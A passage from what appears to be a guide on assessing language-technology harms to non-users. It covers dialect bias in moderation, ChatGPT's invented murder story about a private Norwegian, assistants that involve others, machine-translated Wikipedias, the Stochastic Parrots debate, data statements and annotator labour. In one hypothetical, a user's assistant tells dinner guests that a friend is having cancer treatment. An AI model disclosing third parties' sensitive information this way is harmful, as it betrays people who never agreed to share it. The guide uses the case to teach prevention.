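Rewriting the policy helped some systems, but not always by improving their judgement. When Chance and Chang changed the policy for ShieldGemma, a moderation model from Google, to allow reclaimed language, its scores fell by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed uses and 0.06 for insults. It therefore flagged fewer harmless posts but was more likely to miss real abuse. The study covers slurs rather than dialect as such, and several of the models it tested, such as GPT-4o, are no longer current.

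False flags and missed abuse can also fall on the same people. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, tested five open systems in eleven languages. They used harmless sentences that resemble hate speech, such as a quotation from a hateful post in a reply condemning it, and hateful sentences without slurs or swearing. These are the results for Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, a moderation model from 2025, in three of the languages:

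| Language | Harmless sentences flagged | Implicit hate missed |
|---|---|---|
| English | 26.2% | 8.6% |
| Arabic | 28.7% | 63.4% |
| Hindi in Latin script | 19.9% | 77.1% |

The model flagged few harmless sentences from Hindi speakers because it flagged few of their sentences of any kind, so looking only at false flags would make it seem to treat them best. Two of the three authors work for a company that makes online-safety software, and the moderation models were built for judging requests to chatbots, so the exact rates may not carry over to a forum. But counting both kinds of error for each language is a sound method, and it would also work for dialects. *Not Safe for All* (2026) tested the safety filters of image generators on five English dialects and found errors in both directions. One filter's rate of blocking harmless prompts was 28 percentage points higher for Chicano English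 than for Standard American English, while another filter was slightly worse at catching toxic prompts in African American English.

Information that helped human annotators may not help a language model. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) found that models associated tweets in African American English with more negative traits, and that naming the dialect made this worse for some traits. This matters for labelling too, because developers now use language models as annotators. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) reached the conclusion in its title by testing 19 models on pairs of texts that had the same content but differed in dialect.

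### Breaking the chain after the filter

A biased score affects a post only when a platform acts on it. Ghimire built a teaching tool with an adjustable threshold to make this point. Suppose a harmless post scores 0.30 in Standard American English and 0.54 in African American English. A platform that removes everything above 0.50 takes down only the African American English version. A threshold of 0.60 leaves both versions up, but it also leaves up more abuse, including abuse of people who speak African American English.

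Sending flagged posts to a human reviewer avoids some of this trade-off. If a filter wrongly flags 463 of 1,000 harmless posts in one dialect and 90 in another, and reviewers restore nine in ten of those posts, about 46 and 9 stay down. The ratio between the groups is unchanged, but far fewer people lose a post. This works only if the reviewers understand the dialect that is flagged more often. If they read it as the 2019 annotators did, they will uphold many of the mistakes, and the platform may take their agreement as proof that the filter is accurate.

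An author can appeal only if the platform says it has removed the post. If the platform instead shows the post to fewer people, the author may think nobody was interested, and the people who would have read it don't know it exists.

### A false statement about a private person

In March 2025 noyb, a privacy organisation based in Vienna, filed a complaint with Norway's data protection authority on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public profile. He had asked ChatGPT who he was, and it answered with an invented story in which he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder the third and received a 21-year prison sentence. Some details were true, including his home town and the number and sex of his children.

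A language model produces text like this because it continues a question with plausible words, whether or not it has learned anything about the person. The true details made the story more dangerous, since an acquaintance who recognised them would have more reason to believe the rest. A reader who believed the story could have harmed Holmen by repeating it or, for example, turning him down for a job, though nobody has shown that this happened. He said that what scared him most was that somebody could read the story and believe it.

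The complaint relied on the European data protection rule that personal data must be accurate. noyb asked the authority to fine OpenAI and order it to delete the defamatory output and adjust its model. OpenAI replied that the complaint concerned an older version of ChatGPT, and that the ability to search the web had since made its answers more accurate. noyb accepted that ChatGPT no longer called Holmen a murderer, but argued that the false information might remain inside the model.

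The two sides disagree about what accuracy requires of a chatbot. A developer can say that its model holds no file on Holmen to correct, only numbers that make some words more likely than others. The developer can also say that it warns users to check important facts. noyb answers that a company can't publish false information about people and avoid the law by adding a notice that some of it may be untrue. noyb's argument seems stronger with respect to the person described. The warning is addressed to the reader, and if the reader ignores it, it does nothing for the person described, who isn't present.

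OpenAI's change shows where a developer can intervene to prevent such harm. If a chatbot searches for a private person and finds nothing, it can report that. It can also link each claim to a source so that the reader can check it. Both measures can fail, because a search may find another person with the same name, and a link may lead to a page that doesn't support the claim.

Holmen discovered the story only because he happened to use the chatbot and ask about himself. Others could ask about themselves and still miss a false story, since a chatbot may answer the same question differently each time. If a false story appears in 2% of answers about someone, and he asks ten times, he has an 18% chance of seeing it (1 − 0.98¹⁰). If 200 other people each ask about him once, about four of them will see it.

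### Assistants that involve other people

Chatbots are increasingly becoming assistants that remember past conversations, read a user's email and send messages. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others*, reviewed 58 studies, published up to September 2026, of what happens when an assistant designed around one user begins to involve others. They identified five pathways:

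| Pathway | How other people become involved | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shared use | Several people use the same assistant or account | Parents read a child's conversations with it |
| Interaction across users | One person's assistant deals with other people or their assistants | It writes to a colleague to ask for information |
| Shared infrastructure | Separate users' assistants depend on the same storage or model | Two users' sessions share a store of data that doesn't keep them apart |
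| Information about others | A user's files and messages describe other people | It reads a friend's emails in the user's inbox |
| Sensing | Microphones or cameras pick up people nearby | A wearable assistant records a conversation on a train |

The review groups the resulting problems into five areas of risk:

- errors about who is speaking, who is being addressed and when the assistant should respond
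- information about one person reaching another who should not have it
- failures to coordinate a group, such as a travel plan that leaves out one traveller's needs
- confusion over who may give the assistant instructions or use somebody's resources
- social disruption, such as family members monitoring each other's conversations, or damage to a person's reputation.

Holmen's case falls outside the five pathways because the model made up the story about him instead of getting it from someone's inbox or microphone. Chen and colleagues did not search systematically for legal cases, and they included only studies that showed an assistant's normal operation extending to people other than the user. The pathways therefore describe how real information about non-users gets into an assistant, and a team needs to consider invented information separately.

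Research has concentrated on people who deal with an assistant directly. The review found 118 distinct risks in the 58 studies and made 123 entries for the people they involved. Only 23 entries (19%) concerned people involved indirectly, eight through information about them and 15 through sensing. But 41 of the entries that the review counts as direct were for people who receive an assistant's messages or are affected by its actions. Many of them would not call themselves users, since a colleague who receives an email from someone's assistant may never have used one. The counts describe what researchers have studied and do not show how often harm occurs.

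Information that everyone involved shared willingly can still cause harm. In a hypothetical example, Sam emails his friend Dana that he has a hospital appointment, and Dana puts "drive Sam to oncology" in her calendar. When she asks her assistant to move a dinner with six friends, it combines the email with the calendar entry and explains in its message to the guests that Sam is having cancer treatment. Sam trusted Dana with the information, but he never agreed to share it with the other guests, and he first hears of the message when one of them asks how he is.

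The developer could have prevented this by limiting the assistant to that evening's calendar entries, which were all it needed, or by making it check whether each recipient already knew a sensitive fact before including it. Dana could have caught the problem by reading the message before it went out. Sam had no control over any of these steps, although the information was about him.

Researchers have tested some measures of this sort, including restricting what an assistant discloses based on the recipient and purpose, filtering out bystanders' voices, and cropping images before sending them to a remote model. Studies implemented responses to only 32 of the 118 risks (27%). They only suggested responses to another 70, and the reviewers found none for the remaining 16. More than half of the studies were preprints, so some of their findings may change.

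These protections can have drawbacks for the people they are meant to help. To exclude a bystander's voice, for instance, an assistant may need to process that voice to work out who is speaking. Chen and colleagues recommend measuring both how many leaks a protection prevents and how much extra information about people it collects.

### Machine-translated Wikipedias

Some harms have no single victim who could complain. In September 2025 MIT Technology Review reported on how machine translation had affected Wikipedia's editions in small languages. Kenneth Wehr, who managed the Greenlandic edition, had found that people who did not speak Greenlandic had written almost all of its articles, and that many of the later ones were poor machine translations. He deleted most of them and asked for the edition to be closed, and Wikipedia's language committee agreed. Volunteers on four editions in African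 languages estimated that 40% to 60% of their articles were uncorrected machine translations.

The people adding such articles often mean well and may believe they are helping a small language. But Wikipedia is one of the largest sources of text in many of these languages, so developers use it to train machine translators and chatbots. Suppose speakers of a language have written 1,000 articles and outsiders add 4,000 machine translations of similar length, so that speakers have written 20% of the text. A developer trains a new translator on all of it, and the new translator picks up the mistakes in the machine translations. If outsiders then use it to add another 5,000 articles, the speakers' share falls to 10%.

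Most developers don't publish their training data, so it is hard to prove that a particular mistake in a model came from a particular article. The volunteers' percentages are also estimates. Still, bad articles can cause mistakes in a model if developers train on them without removing them first, and nobody can remove them reliably without knowing the language.

Speakers can suffer from a language tool's mistakes without using Wikipedia or a translator. A school may adopt teaching materials that someone wrote with a faulty tool, or an agency may send out letters in a version of the language that nobody speaks. Children learning the language may take the mistakes for correct usage. The community also loses some control over what counts as its language.

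Researchers call one form of this loss erasure. The term can be vague, and Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP*, set out six things that anyone who claims to have found it should specify. Their example is a program that summarises news. From an article about a police shooting, it produces a sentence saying that a man "died in an officer-involved shooting", which obscures who shot him. In the table below, the middle column gives their example and the right-hand column applies the same six parts to a translator trained on a flooded Wikipedia:

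| Part of the definition | News summary | Small-language translator |
|---|---|---|
| Target: what is erased | The role of the police in the death | The language as its speakers write it |
| Object of analysis: where to look | The program's summary | The translator's output |
| Background conditions: the pattern not to repeat | News reports that play down police violence | Policies that suppressed minority languages |
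| Base knowledge: what the output should reflect | The original article | The source text and speakers' usage |
| Alternative: a better output | "Police officers shot and killed him" | A sentence that a fluent speaker would accept |
| De-emphasis: how the output falls short | Wording that hides who acted | Invented or borrowed forms in place of the speakers' own |

On this definition, a mistranslated train time counts as erasure only if the mistake plays something down and repeats a pattern that people have reason to object to. The definition also prevents unfair accusations, such as claiming that a summary erased a person's nationality when the original article never mentioned it and readers had no reason to expect it.

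The test leaves room for disagreement because someone has to choose the background conditions and the better alternative. Speakers may disagree about which spelling or dialect a translator should use, and a model that follows one group's choice could erase another's. Liu and colleagues often had to infer what a better output would be from how earlier studies measured erasure, because few of those studies specified one. They apply their definition only to what systems produce, but note that the object of analysis can also be how people build a system, including how they select its training data. A team could therefore use the same six parts to examine a developer's decision to train on thousands of unchecked articles.

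An imperfect article may be better than none for a reader who needs the information, knows the text is machine-translated and cannot read it in another language. This defence is weaker for a language such as Greenlandic, many of whose speakers can also read Danish, and for text that carries no warning. It also leaves out the people who will use the next machine translator.

The translator's supplier could help keep bad translations out of training text by withholding languages in which fluent speakers reject most of its output, or by labelling the output so that developers can exclude it. Wikipedia's editors could require a speaker to approve each article before publication. A developer could pay speakers to check a sample of its training text. Closing a Wikipedia edition would keep bad text away from readers, but it would also remove a place where speakers could have written something better.

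### Questions to ask about non-users

The stakeholder grid shows a team which kinds of people to identify. For people who never use the tool, it helps to ask who is talked about, who is judged by the output, who is harmed when the output spreads, and how any of them would find out or complain.

A tool's input and output can both mention people who never use it. On the benefits line, a caller may mention that her former husband has started a new job. If the summary wrongly lists him as living with her, the office may stop her payment and start asking questions about him. The team can look for such errors by checking every statement about a third person in a sample of summaries against the recordings. To test a chatbot, the team can ask it about private individuals who have agreed to take part. Even if none of 50 independent answers contains a false accusation, the true rate could still be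 as high as about 6%, at the 95% confidence level.

People whose messages are classified by a tool may never see the result. Suppose the benefits office buys software that marks angry messages so that staff can handle them with caution. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) found that the best-performing emotion classifiers it tested were more likely to detect anger wrongly in texts with many features of African American English. Two of the language models it tested also missed joy in such texts three and a half to four times as often. The office would need to measure false alarms and missed cases for each language variety, and find out how staff treat marked messages. If staff give them shorter answers, false alarms harm writers who were not angry.

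To find out who is affected as the output spreads, the team has to follow it after it leaves the tool. A wrong summary does limited damage if one adviser reads it and deletes it. But if the office copies it into the caller's file, shares the file with a housing agency and later trains a new model on old files, the error can reach people who don't know where it came from. The team should record where each kind of output goes and how long it stays there, and mark machine-written text so that someone can find and remove it.

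The last question is often the hardest to answer well. The construction worker found out about the mistranslation when the police came for him, and Sam found out what had happened in his case when a friend mentioned his illness. For each group of non-users, the team should write down when its members would first learn of a mistake. If they would learn of it only after the harm, or never, the organisation can't rely on complaints and has to look for mistakes itself.

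People who do find out need a way to complain without an account and without knowing exactly what the tool produced, since they may have heard of it second-hand. Whoever handles the complaint needs access to the output and a list of those who received it, because correcting the office's copy doesn't help if the housing agency still has the old one. The team can test this before release by planting a false statement about a volunteer in a test file. The volunteer, who has no account, then tries to get every copy corrected, and the team records how long it takes.

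## Checking whose words and labour the tool is built on

A team that has traced where a phone line's output goes also needs to find out whose words and labour went into building the line. In Bender's grid, these people are the annotators, who label a language tool's data, and the unwitting contributors, whose words are used to train it. The tool will probably work best for people who talk like the contributors. The supplier may also have harmed people in either group before anyone made a call.

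### Who writes the text that models learn from

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) is the best-known criticism of training language models on huge collections of web text. Two of its four authors, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, worked at Google, which reportedly fired them over the paper, though Google gave other reasons. Models were growing fast at the time. Google's BERT had 340 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and was trained on 16 gigabytes of text. About two years later, Google's Switch-C had 1.57 trillion and was trained on 745 gigabytes.

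Bender and colleagues argue that even a very large collection of web text fails to represent everyone, because each step in collecting it favours people who are already well represented. Younger people and people in rich countries are more likely to be online, and only some of them write on the sites that developers draw on. OpenAI gathered the text for GPT-2 by following links from Reddit. In a 2016 survey, 67% of Reddit's American users were men and 64% were aged 18 to 29. Surveys of Wikipedia's contributors found that between 8.8% and 15% were women or girls.

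Harassment drives some people off large sites, and moderators can make this worse. One researcher documented cases in which Twitter suspended people who had received death threats but not the people who had sent them. Some older people prefer to discuss ageism on blogs, but few sites link to them, so software that finds pages by following links is likely to miss these blogs.

Developers then filter what they have collected. For GPT-3, OpenAI trained a classifier to pick out web pages resembling those it had used for GPT-2, so Reddit users' tastes influenced the selection a second time. The developers of another collection, which Google used for Switch-C, discarded every page containing any of about 400 words, mostly related to sex. This removes a lot of pornography, but it also removes pages on which gay men talk about their own lives, because the list includes "twink", a slang word for a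 young gay man.

Moderate disadvantages at each step can compound into a large one. Suppose a group makes up 20% of a population. Its members are 75% as likely as others to be online, those online write half as much on the sites that developers collect, and the filter keeps 80% as much of what they write. Their text has a relative weight of 0.20 × 0.75 × 0.50 × 0.80 = 0.06, against 0.80 for everyone else, so it makes up about 7% of the collection. Collecting ten times as much text in the same way would leave that share unchanged.

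The Reddit and Wikipedia figures were already a few years old in 2021, and today's models are trained on different collections of text from GPT-2's. The reasoning still applies to any developer who takes text from the web without correcting for who wrote it.

A skewed collection also affects what a model learns about the people who didn't write it. Bender and colleagues cite research that found that texts about mental illness mentioned gun violence, homelessness and drug addiction too often, and that BERT associated phrases about disabled people with more negative words. They recommend choosing what to put into a collection instead of taking everything and trying to remove the worst. They also want developers to budget for documentation and collect no more than they can document. A developer who skips this ends up with "documentation debt", a collection that is undocumented and too large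 to document afterwards.

### Whether size is the problem

In *A criticism of Stochastic Parrots*, the NLP researcher Yoav Goldberg (2021) endorsed most of the paper but thought its title, which asks whether language models can be too big, wrongly focused on size. He argued that a small model can also learn from bad text and be just as racist and hard to interpret. A model with more parameters doesn't always need more computing either, since Switch-C was among the more efficient ones. Goldberg feared that people would conclude that small models were safe. When Gebru replied that "size" included the size of the training data, he answered that the paper showed only that size is not enough, not that it is harmful.

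He seems to be right about bias. A supplier offering the benefits office a speech recogniser should face the same questions whether the model is small or large. But he goes too far in claiming that none of the paper's concerns is about size. The paper cites evidence that larger models are easier to prompt into revealing personal information from their training data, and a larger training set is also harder to document.

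Goldberg also objected that the authors wanted models to reflect the world as they thought it should be, and presented this political view as if nobody could disagree. He argued that a model of how people use language should include slurs, because people use them. A classifier trained without slurs can't recognise them, and a historian studying old newspapers needs a model that captures their prejudices. One reader replied that text scraped from the web is not a faithful record of how people use language. The reader added that the paper mostly describes what could happen if people saw a biased model's output, not what every model must contain.

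Much of this disagreement goes away once a team has a particular use in mind. An abuse filter needs examples of slurs, including friendly uses, while a phone line that reads out the status of a claim doesn't need to output them.

### Whether models are still "parrots"

The title's metaphor describes a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to probabilities, "without any reference to meaning". "Stochastic" means random according to a probability distribution, so a stochastic parrot need not repeat its training text word for word. In a 2024 interview, *Unsafe AI for Education* (Bender, Costello and colleagues, 2025), Bender recalled that she and her co-authors felt they were on thin ice with this part of the paper. In late 2020 people mostly used language models as components, for example to help a speech recogniser choose between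 likely transcripts. The paper warned that readers would mistake generated text for the words of someone accountable for them. Millions of people now ask chatbots for information, so the warning applies far more widely.

The claim about meaning has held up less well. The authors relied partly on tests in which models like BERT did well by exploiting accidental clues in the questions. Later models can do things that are hard to explain that way:

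- *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI* (2025) points to models that handle newly invented expressions, which can't have been in their training data, after seeing a few examples in the prompt.
- *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) notes that developers train models further after the word-prediction stage and connect them to tools, so the original training task doesn't set the limit of what the finished system can do.
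- *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) reports evidence of abstraction based on meaning, from tests resembling invented languages. The study covered only five models, and the researchers couldn't guarantee that the commercial ones had never met the rules.

*Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, a 2026 essay, separates several claims that people make with the phrase "stochastic parrot". It says the idea that a model only records which words follow which has been refuted, and observes that models now reason at expert level in research mathematics. A reader recalled in a comment on the essay that an earlier paper by Bender and Alexander Koller had said no pure language model could even complete "Three plus five equals". The claim about accountability holds up best, because a model can't answer for what it tells people in the way a person can.

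Mitchell and Bender, two of the original authors, now state the "stochastic parrots" claim more narrowly. Mitchell wrote in 2026 that whole AI systems, as opposed to language models, are not stochastic parrots. AInauten's *Emily Bender rückt Stochastic Parrots gerade* (2026), a summary of an IEEE Spectrum interview, reports Bender's position that the phrase was only ever meant for language models that generate text.

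Progress has weakened one other claim. Bender and colleagues expected retraining models to be too expensive for companies to keep up with changes in how people talk about, say, race or sexual harassment, but companies now release new models several times a year and let them search the web.

The argument about whether a model understands language matters less for assessing a tool than its fame suggests. A group's share of the training text, say 7%, is the same whether or not the model understands that text. Calling a model a parrot may also make an assessor careless. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) raises the concern that people who think of the technology as a parrot will see less need to regulate it.

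### Who bears the environmental cost

Bender and colleagues also asked who bears the burden of the energy that language models use. Their figures date from 2021 or earlier and are no guide to a model's energy use or emissions in 2026, and one of them was badly wrong. They cited an estimate that training a translation model, including an automated search for the best design, had emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about 5 tonnes a year for an average person. Later in 2021 David Patterson and colleagues, most of them at Google, where the search was run, put its emissions at about 3.2 tonnes. Bender and colleagues also reported that one training run of BERT took roughly as much energy as a flight across America.

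The environmental argument in "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" is mainly about fairness. In 2021, the benefits of large English models went mostly to people who could afford a smart speaker and spoke a variety of English it could handle, while climate change did its worst damage elsewhere. "Stochastic Parrots" asks whether it is fair for people in the Maldives, or the 800,000 people affected by floods in Sudan, to suffer the environmental harm from English models when nobody was building similar ones for Dhivehi or Sudanese Arabic. Models now cover many more languages, so the contrast is less stark. But a person who gets nothing from a tool and suffers some of its environmental harm is still an indirect stakeholder.

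A single benefits office can do little for people in the Maldives, so it might leave them off a list limited to groups that would change a decision. Energy use should still have its own line, because it can affect the choice between two suppliers. Bender and colleagues warn that running a model may use more energy than training it. Suppose training takes 500 megawatt-hours and each use takes 1 watt-hour. At two million uses a day, running the model takes 2 megawatt-hours daily and matches the training energy after 250 days. A team should therefore ask about energy per use as well as for training. Bender recommends small systems built for one purpose. That advice suits a phone line that books appointments, provided the small model understands the callers.

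### Data statements

To find out whose words a tool learned from, someone has to have written it down. Bender and Friedman (2018), in *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing*, proposed a standard form for this. A data statement describes a collection of language data so that readers can see which people and styles it represents and which it leaves out. The first version had a long form and a summary of 60 to 100 words. Here is how the main fields of the long form might look for the recordings behind the hypothetical benefits line:

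| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Curation rationale | 1,000 hours of calls to benefits offices in three cities, which the supplier used because the offices already had them |
| Language variety | English; 4% of the hours are in this city's local dialect |
| Speaker demographic | Adults; nobody asked callers their age, ethnicity or whether they have a speech condition |
| Annotator demographic | Twelve transcribers, none of whom speaks the dialect |
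| Speech situation | Unscripted phone conversations with a member of staff |
| Text characteristics | Questions about claims, with many names, dates and sums of money |
| Recording quality | Ordinary telephone sound, often with background noise |

The long form also has a field for anything else that matters and an appendix on where the data came from.

The office can compare each entry with its own callers. If 30% of them speak the dialect, the office should expect more errors for those callers, as Koenecke and colleagues found for Black speakers, because the training recordings contain little of it. The transcribers may also have misheard the dialect, in which case the recogniser was trained on their mistakes. The recordings include no children, though some twelve-year-olds ring for their parents. The recorded callers were also talking to a person, and people may speak differently to a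 machine.

A mismatch between the test data and the city's speakers can hide all this. Suppose the recogniser gets 8% of words wrong in standard English and 24% in the dialect, and the supplier tests it on calls from the same collection, where the dialect's share is 4%. The average error rate is 0.96 × 8% + 0.04 × 24%, or about 8.6%. In this city, where the dialect's share is 30%, it would be 0.70 × 8% + 0.30 × 24%, or 12.8%, and the dialect speakers would still get 24%. The office would be wrong to rely on the supplier's figure, even though it is accurate for the calls tested.

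A mismatch shows the office where to look for problems, but the office still has to measure how well the tool works there. A recogniser might work well on a dialect that was rare in its training data if the dialect's sounds are close to the standard's.

Bender says that buyers should ask whether a tool is likely to work for their own clientele, and that policymakers can require automated services to work for every language variety people speak in the community. If a tool analyses other people's words, buyers should also ask what it will expose and what it will miss.

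### Later versions and their limits

*A Guide for Creating and Documenting Language Datasets with Data Statements* (McMillan-Major and Bender, 2024) sets out the third version of the data statement form, which has 17 sections. The new sections include preprocessing, limitations, ethical review, distribution and maintenance. "Speaker demographic" has become "language user demographic", which also suits people who sign. Bender (2024) says this version builds on McMillan-Major's research on what dataset designers can learn from Deaf and Indigenous communities, and that it should help people plan a collection as well as describe one. It is better to use the form when planning, because a supplier can ask speakers about themselves during recording but often can't find them afterwards.

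Getting developers to use the form is a separate problem, which McMillan-Major, Bender and Friedman (2024) address in *Data Statements*. *Right the docs* (2023) examined how developers document voice datasets and found that many of the datasets didn't record the speakers' characteristics. One practitioner suggested a simple screen for new speakers to fill in before recording. A buyer may therefore receive a data statement with the speakers' characteristics, its most useful field, left blank. The blank is still informative, because it shows that the supplier has no basis for claiming that the data represents the buyer's callers.

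The form is hardest to fill in for the collections used to train large language models. *The Pile* (2021), an 800-gigabyte collection of text, has both a data statement and a datasheet, a similar form for data of any kind. Documentation at that scale is therefore possible, but nobody can ask the author of every web page how old they are or where they grew up. Bender and colleagues propose collecting only what one can document. This would rule out most of today's general-purpose models, and few developers are likely to accept it, but it is a reasonable demand to make of a supplier that has recorded 1,000 hours of calls.

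Bender calls data statements "not a panacea". She expects them to help with unrepresentative data and perhaps with automation bias (trusting a machine's answer too readily), because they remind readers that the answer comes from particular people's words. She doubts they will help with the effects of giving virtual assistants female voices, or with the privacy risk of software that guesses who someone is from how they write. Data statements also create a privacy risk of their own, because a supplier that reports how many callers stammer has to ask them or have someone listen and judge.

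### The people who label the data

A data statement can describe annotators accurately and fully but still leave out how the supplier treated them. Bender lists common abuses, including low or withheld pay, recruitment in countries in economic crisis, exposure to traumatic material without enough psychological support, and the use of prisoners and children. According to AInauten, she now regards exploitative data work as a major harm that the 2021 paper missed.

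In the best-documented case, OpenAI contracted Sama, an outsourcing company, whose workers in Kenya labelled descriptions of violence and abuse. OpenAI later used the labels to reduce the harmful text that ChatGPT produces. *Language Technologies as if People Mattered* (Markl, Hall-Lew and Lai, 2024) recounts that workers alleged exploitative conditions and asked the Kenyan government to investigate. They said that reading such material without adequate preparation or support had seriously harmed their mental and physical health. Sama has since said it will no longer do content moderation or language-processing work.

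Time magazine reported in January 2023 that the workers took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour, while OpenAI's contracts with Sama set a rate of $12.50 an hour. Sama replied that workers could earn up to $3.74 an hour after tax and that the $12.50 also had to cover its other costs. Workers said they read 150 to 250 passages about abuse in a nine-hour shift, or one every two to four minutes, while Sama put the number at 70, or about one every eight minutes.

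A related lawsuit has got further in court. Former Facebook moderators whom Sama employed in Nairobi sued Sama and Meta, Facebook's owner. In September 2024, Kenya's Court of Appeal ruled that Meta could be sued there, but it did not decide whether the moderators or the ChatGPT annotators had been wronged. Medical reports that became public that December diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder in more than 140 of the moderators. The diagnoses are strong evidence that such work can injure people, although the moderators also watched videos and the doctors examined them for the lawsuit. Anyone who cites either dispute in an assessment should check for later decisions.

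### Whether work under economic pressure is voluntary

Nobody forced the Kenyan workers to take the job, and for some of them it was probably the best one available. Treating their agreement as meaningless because they were poor would be patronising. Ending the work can also hurt them. Time reported that when Sama cancelled the OpenAI contracts early, in February 2022, most of the workers moved to lower-paid projects and others lost their jobs.

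On the other hand, people with few alternatives will accept terms that others would turn down, and an employer can take advantage of that. Their agreement shows they preferred the job to unemployment, but it is poor evidence that the pay was fair or the risk acceptable, because they might have agreed to much worse.

It seems best to separate agreeing to the job from agreeing to what it involves. The criteria for informed consent that Friedman and colleagues applied to web browsers are useful here. Workers have been told what the work is if they saw typical passages before signing, rather than expecting ordinary text. They can still decline later if they can skip a passage or move to another project at the same pay, but not if refusing would lose them the job. On the scale of choice from earlier steps, most of this work falls under "refusing has disadvantages", and the employer decides how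 large many of those disadvantages are. Prison labour raises more basic doubts about coercion, and child labour about competence to decide.

The way a supplier pays can also discourage refusal. Suppose the benefits line's transcribers earn $0.20 a recording and finish 30 an hour, making $6 an hour. If one of them hears a caller describe a suicide attempt and needs 15 minutes before she can go on, she loses $1.50. She would lose nothing if the supplier paid by the hour and counted breaks. The team can write hourly pay with paid breaks into the contract, along with counselling in paid time and a warning about distressing calls. It should then ask some transcribers, without their managers present, whether they get any of these.

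### People who never knew they had contributed

Most people whose words train a model have no employer to complain to. In the 2024 interview, Bender accepted the comparison of AI to a laundry, in which a developer mixes many people's work into a "data set" and then treats it as its own. She recalled a presentation in which the US Department of Homeland Security was concerned about the intellectual property in companies' trained models, but not about the people whose work those companies had scraped.

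Bender names four things that contributors may be owed: consent, control, compensation and credit. Applied to a recorded call, they would mean:

- consent: the caller agrees to this use of the recording before it happens
- control: the caller can later limit the use or have the recording deleted
- compensation: the caller gets money or some other benefit in return
- credit: the developer acknowledges whose words it used.

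A person can receive one without the others, as happened to a group of American authors who sued Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, for using their books. In June 2025, federal judge William Alsup ruled that training a model on the books was fair use, which American copyright law permits without the author's agreement, but that building a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic then agreed to destroy the pirated files and pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books before legal fees. Alsup gave the settlement preliminary approval in September 2025.

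The authors and publishers got compensation, years later. They gained no right to be asked next time, because the ruling had allowed the training itself. They also gained little control, because destroying the files does not remove what the models learned from them. The money went only to copyright owners whose books had been registered in the United States in time, so people who had written helpful forum posts, even prolific ones, got nothing.

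Speakers of some languages care more about controlling recordings of their speech than about being paid for them. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, recorded and transcribed Māori speech with its community's help. Markl and colleagues report that it turned down outside developers who wanted to buy or license the recordings. Instead, it trained its own speech recogniser using openly available software designs, then transcribed its radio archive with it. One employee recalled that the authorities had beaten the language out of their grandparents, and objected that "now they want to sell our language back to us as a service".

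OpenAI later trained Whisper, its freely available speech recogniser, on more than a thousand hours of Māori speech, but published no detailed account of where the recordings came from. Markl and colleagues think OpenAI probably took them from the web rather than from Te Hiku's collection, but that either way it did so without meaningful consent from Māori speakers. Te Hiku's control over its own recordings couldn't stop someone from building a Māori recogniser with other people's.

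Some Māori speakers may be glad of a free tool, and a community that withholds its recordings risks being left with worse software from companies that found other data. Te Hiku responded by building the software itself, which takes money and expertise that many smaller communities lack. Markl and colleagues add that open release doesn't benefit everyone equally, because few communities have the computing power to use a large model.

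The dispute also shows why individual consent may not be enough. A speaker can agree to share her own voice, but a recogniser built from a few hundred voices affects everyone who speaks the language. A developer therefore needs to approach both the speakers and an organisation they trust.

The callers whose recordings trained the benefits line are in a weaker position than the authors or Te Hiku. They wouldn't want credit, since publishing their names would reveal that they had claimed benefits. A few dollars would be little comfort to someone whose account of her debts is being played to a stranger. Most of all, they need a real chance to refuse. A message that calls "may be recorded for training" doesn't give them one, because most people will take it to mean training staff, and the only way to refuse is to hang up. The supplier could instead ask after the adviser has dealt with the claim,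 and keep the recording only if the caller agrees. Some would refuse, and the supplier would have to check whether they were mostly speakers of the dialect already underrepresented in its recordings.

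## Forecasting harms with the team, a language model or the people affected

After listing the stakeholders its tool might harm, a team has to work out what could happen to each group, and how. It can make these forecasts itself, get them from a language model, or ask the people affected. Forecasts from different sources tend to cover different harms, so it helps to put them all into the same form.

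### The ethical matrix

The usual form is the ethical matrix, a table with stakeholders in the rows and possible problems in the columns. Ben Mepham developed it to assess biotechnology in food production, and Cathy O'Neil and Hanna Gunn later adapted it to AI, as Buçinca, Pham and colleagues recount in *AHA!* (2023). Each cell holds the harm that one group could suffer from one problem. Part of a matrix for the hypothetical benefits line might look like this:

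| | The line misunderstands a caller | The line reads out the wrong person's claim | The line works as intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caller with no alternative | It drops the "not" from "I have not been paid", so an adviser closes the case and she gets no money | She relies on someone else's date and misses her deadline | The office closes its front desk, and nobody is there to help with a complicated claim |
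| Staff who take over calls | They start from a wrong summary, take longer, and get a poor review | They have to deal with two angry callers and a privacy complaint | The office cuts their jobs |
| Caller's former husband | The summary lists him as living with her, and the office investigates him | A stranger hears what he earns | The office keeps a transcript about him that he has never seen |

Each entry describes what the line does, what somebody does as a result, and what the affected person loses. Including the second step shows where someone could step in. In the first cell, for instance, an adviser could ring the caller before closing the case.

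The last column is easy to leave out, although a more accurate line would make the harms in it more likely.

A matrix of 12 groups and 16 kinds of problem has 192 cells, and few teams will fill them all in carefully. It seems sensible to start with the rows for people who can't refuse the tool.

### Forecasts by the team

Many teams simply brainstorm in a meeting. Buçinca and colleagues interviewed a project manager who helps product teams consider harms. The manager said it was never clear how much such meetings had covered, because some people can't attend and others are having an off day.

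Fairness hazard analysis gives the meeting more structure. Broccia, Lelii and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Hazard Analysis for Socio-Technical Processes*, adapted it from a method that safety engineers use to look for dangers before a detailed design exists. It has four steps:

1. Draw the process, including its people, software, decisions and flows of information.
2. Go through each part and ask how it could lead to unfair treatment.
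3. For each hazard, write down what it could lead to, which later decision it would affect, how serious it would be and how likely it is.
4. Attach a change to the process that would prevent the hazard, detect it or make up for it.

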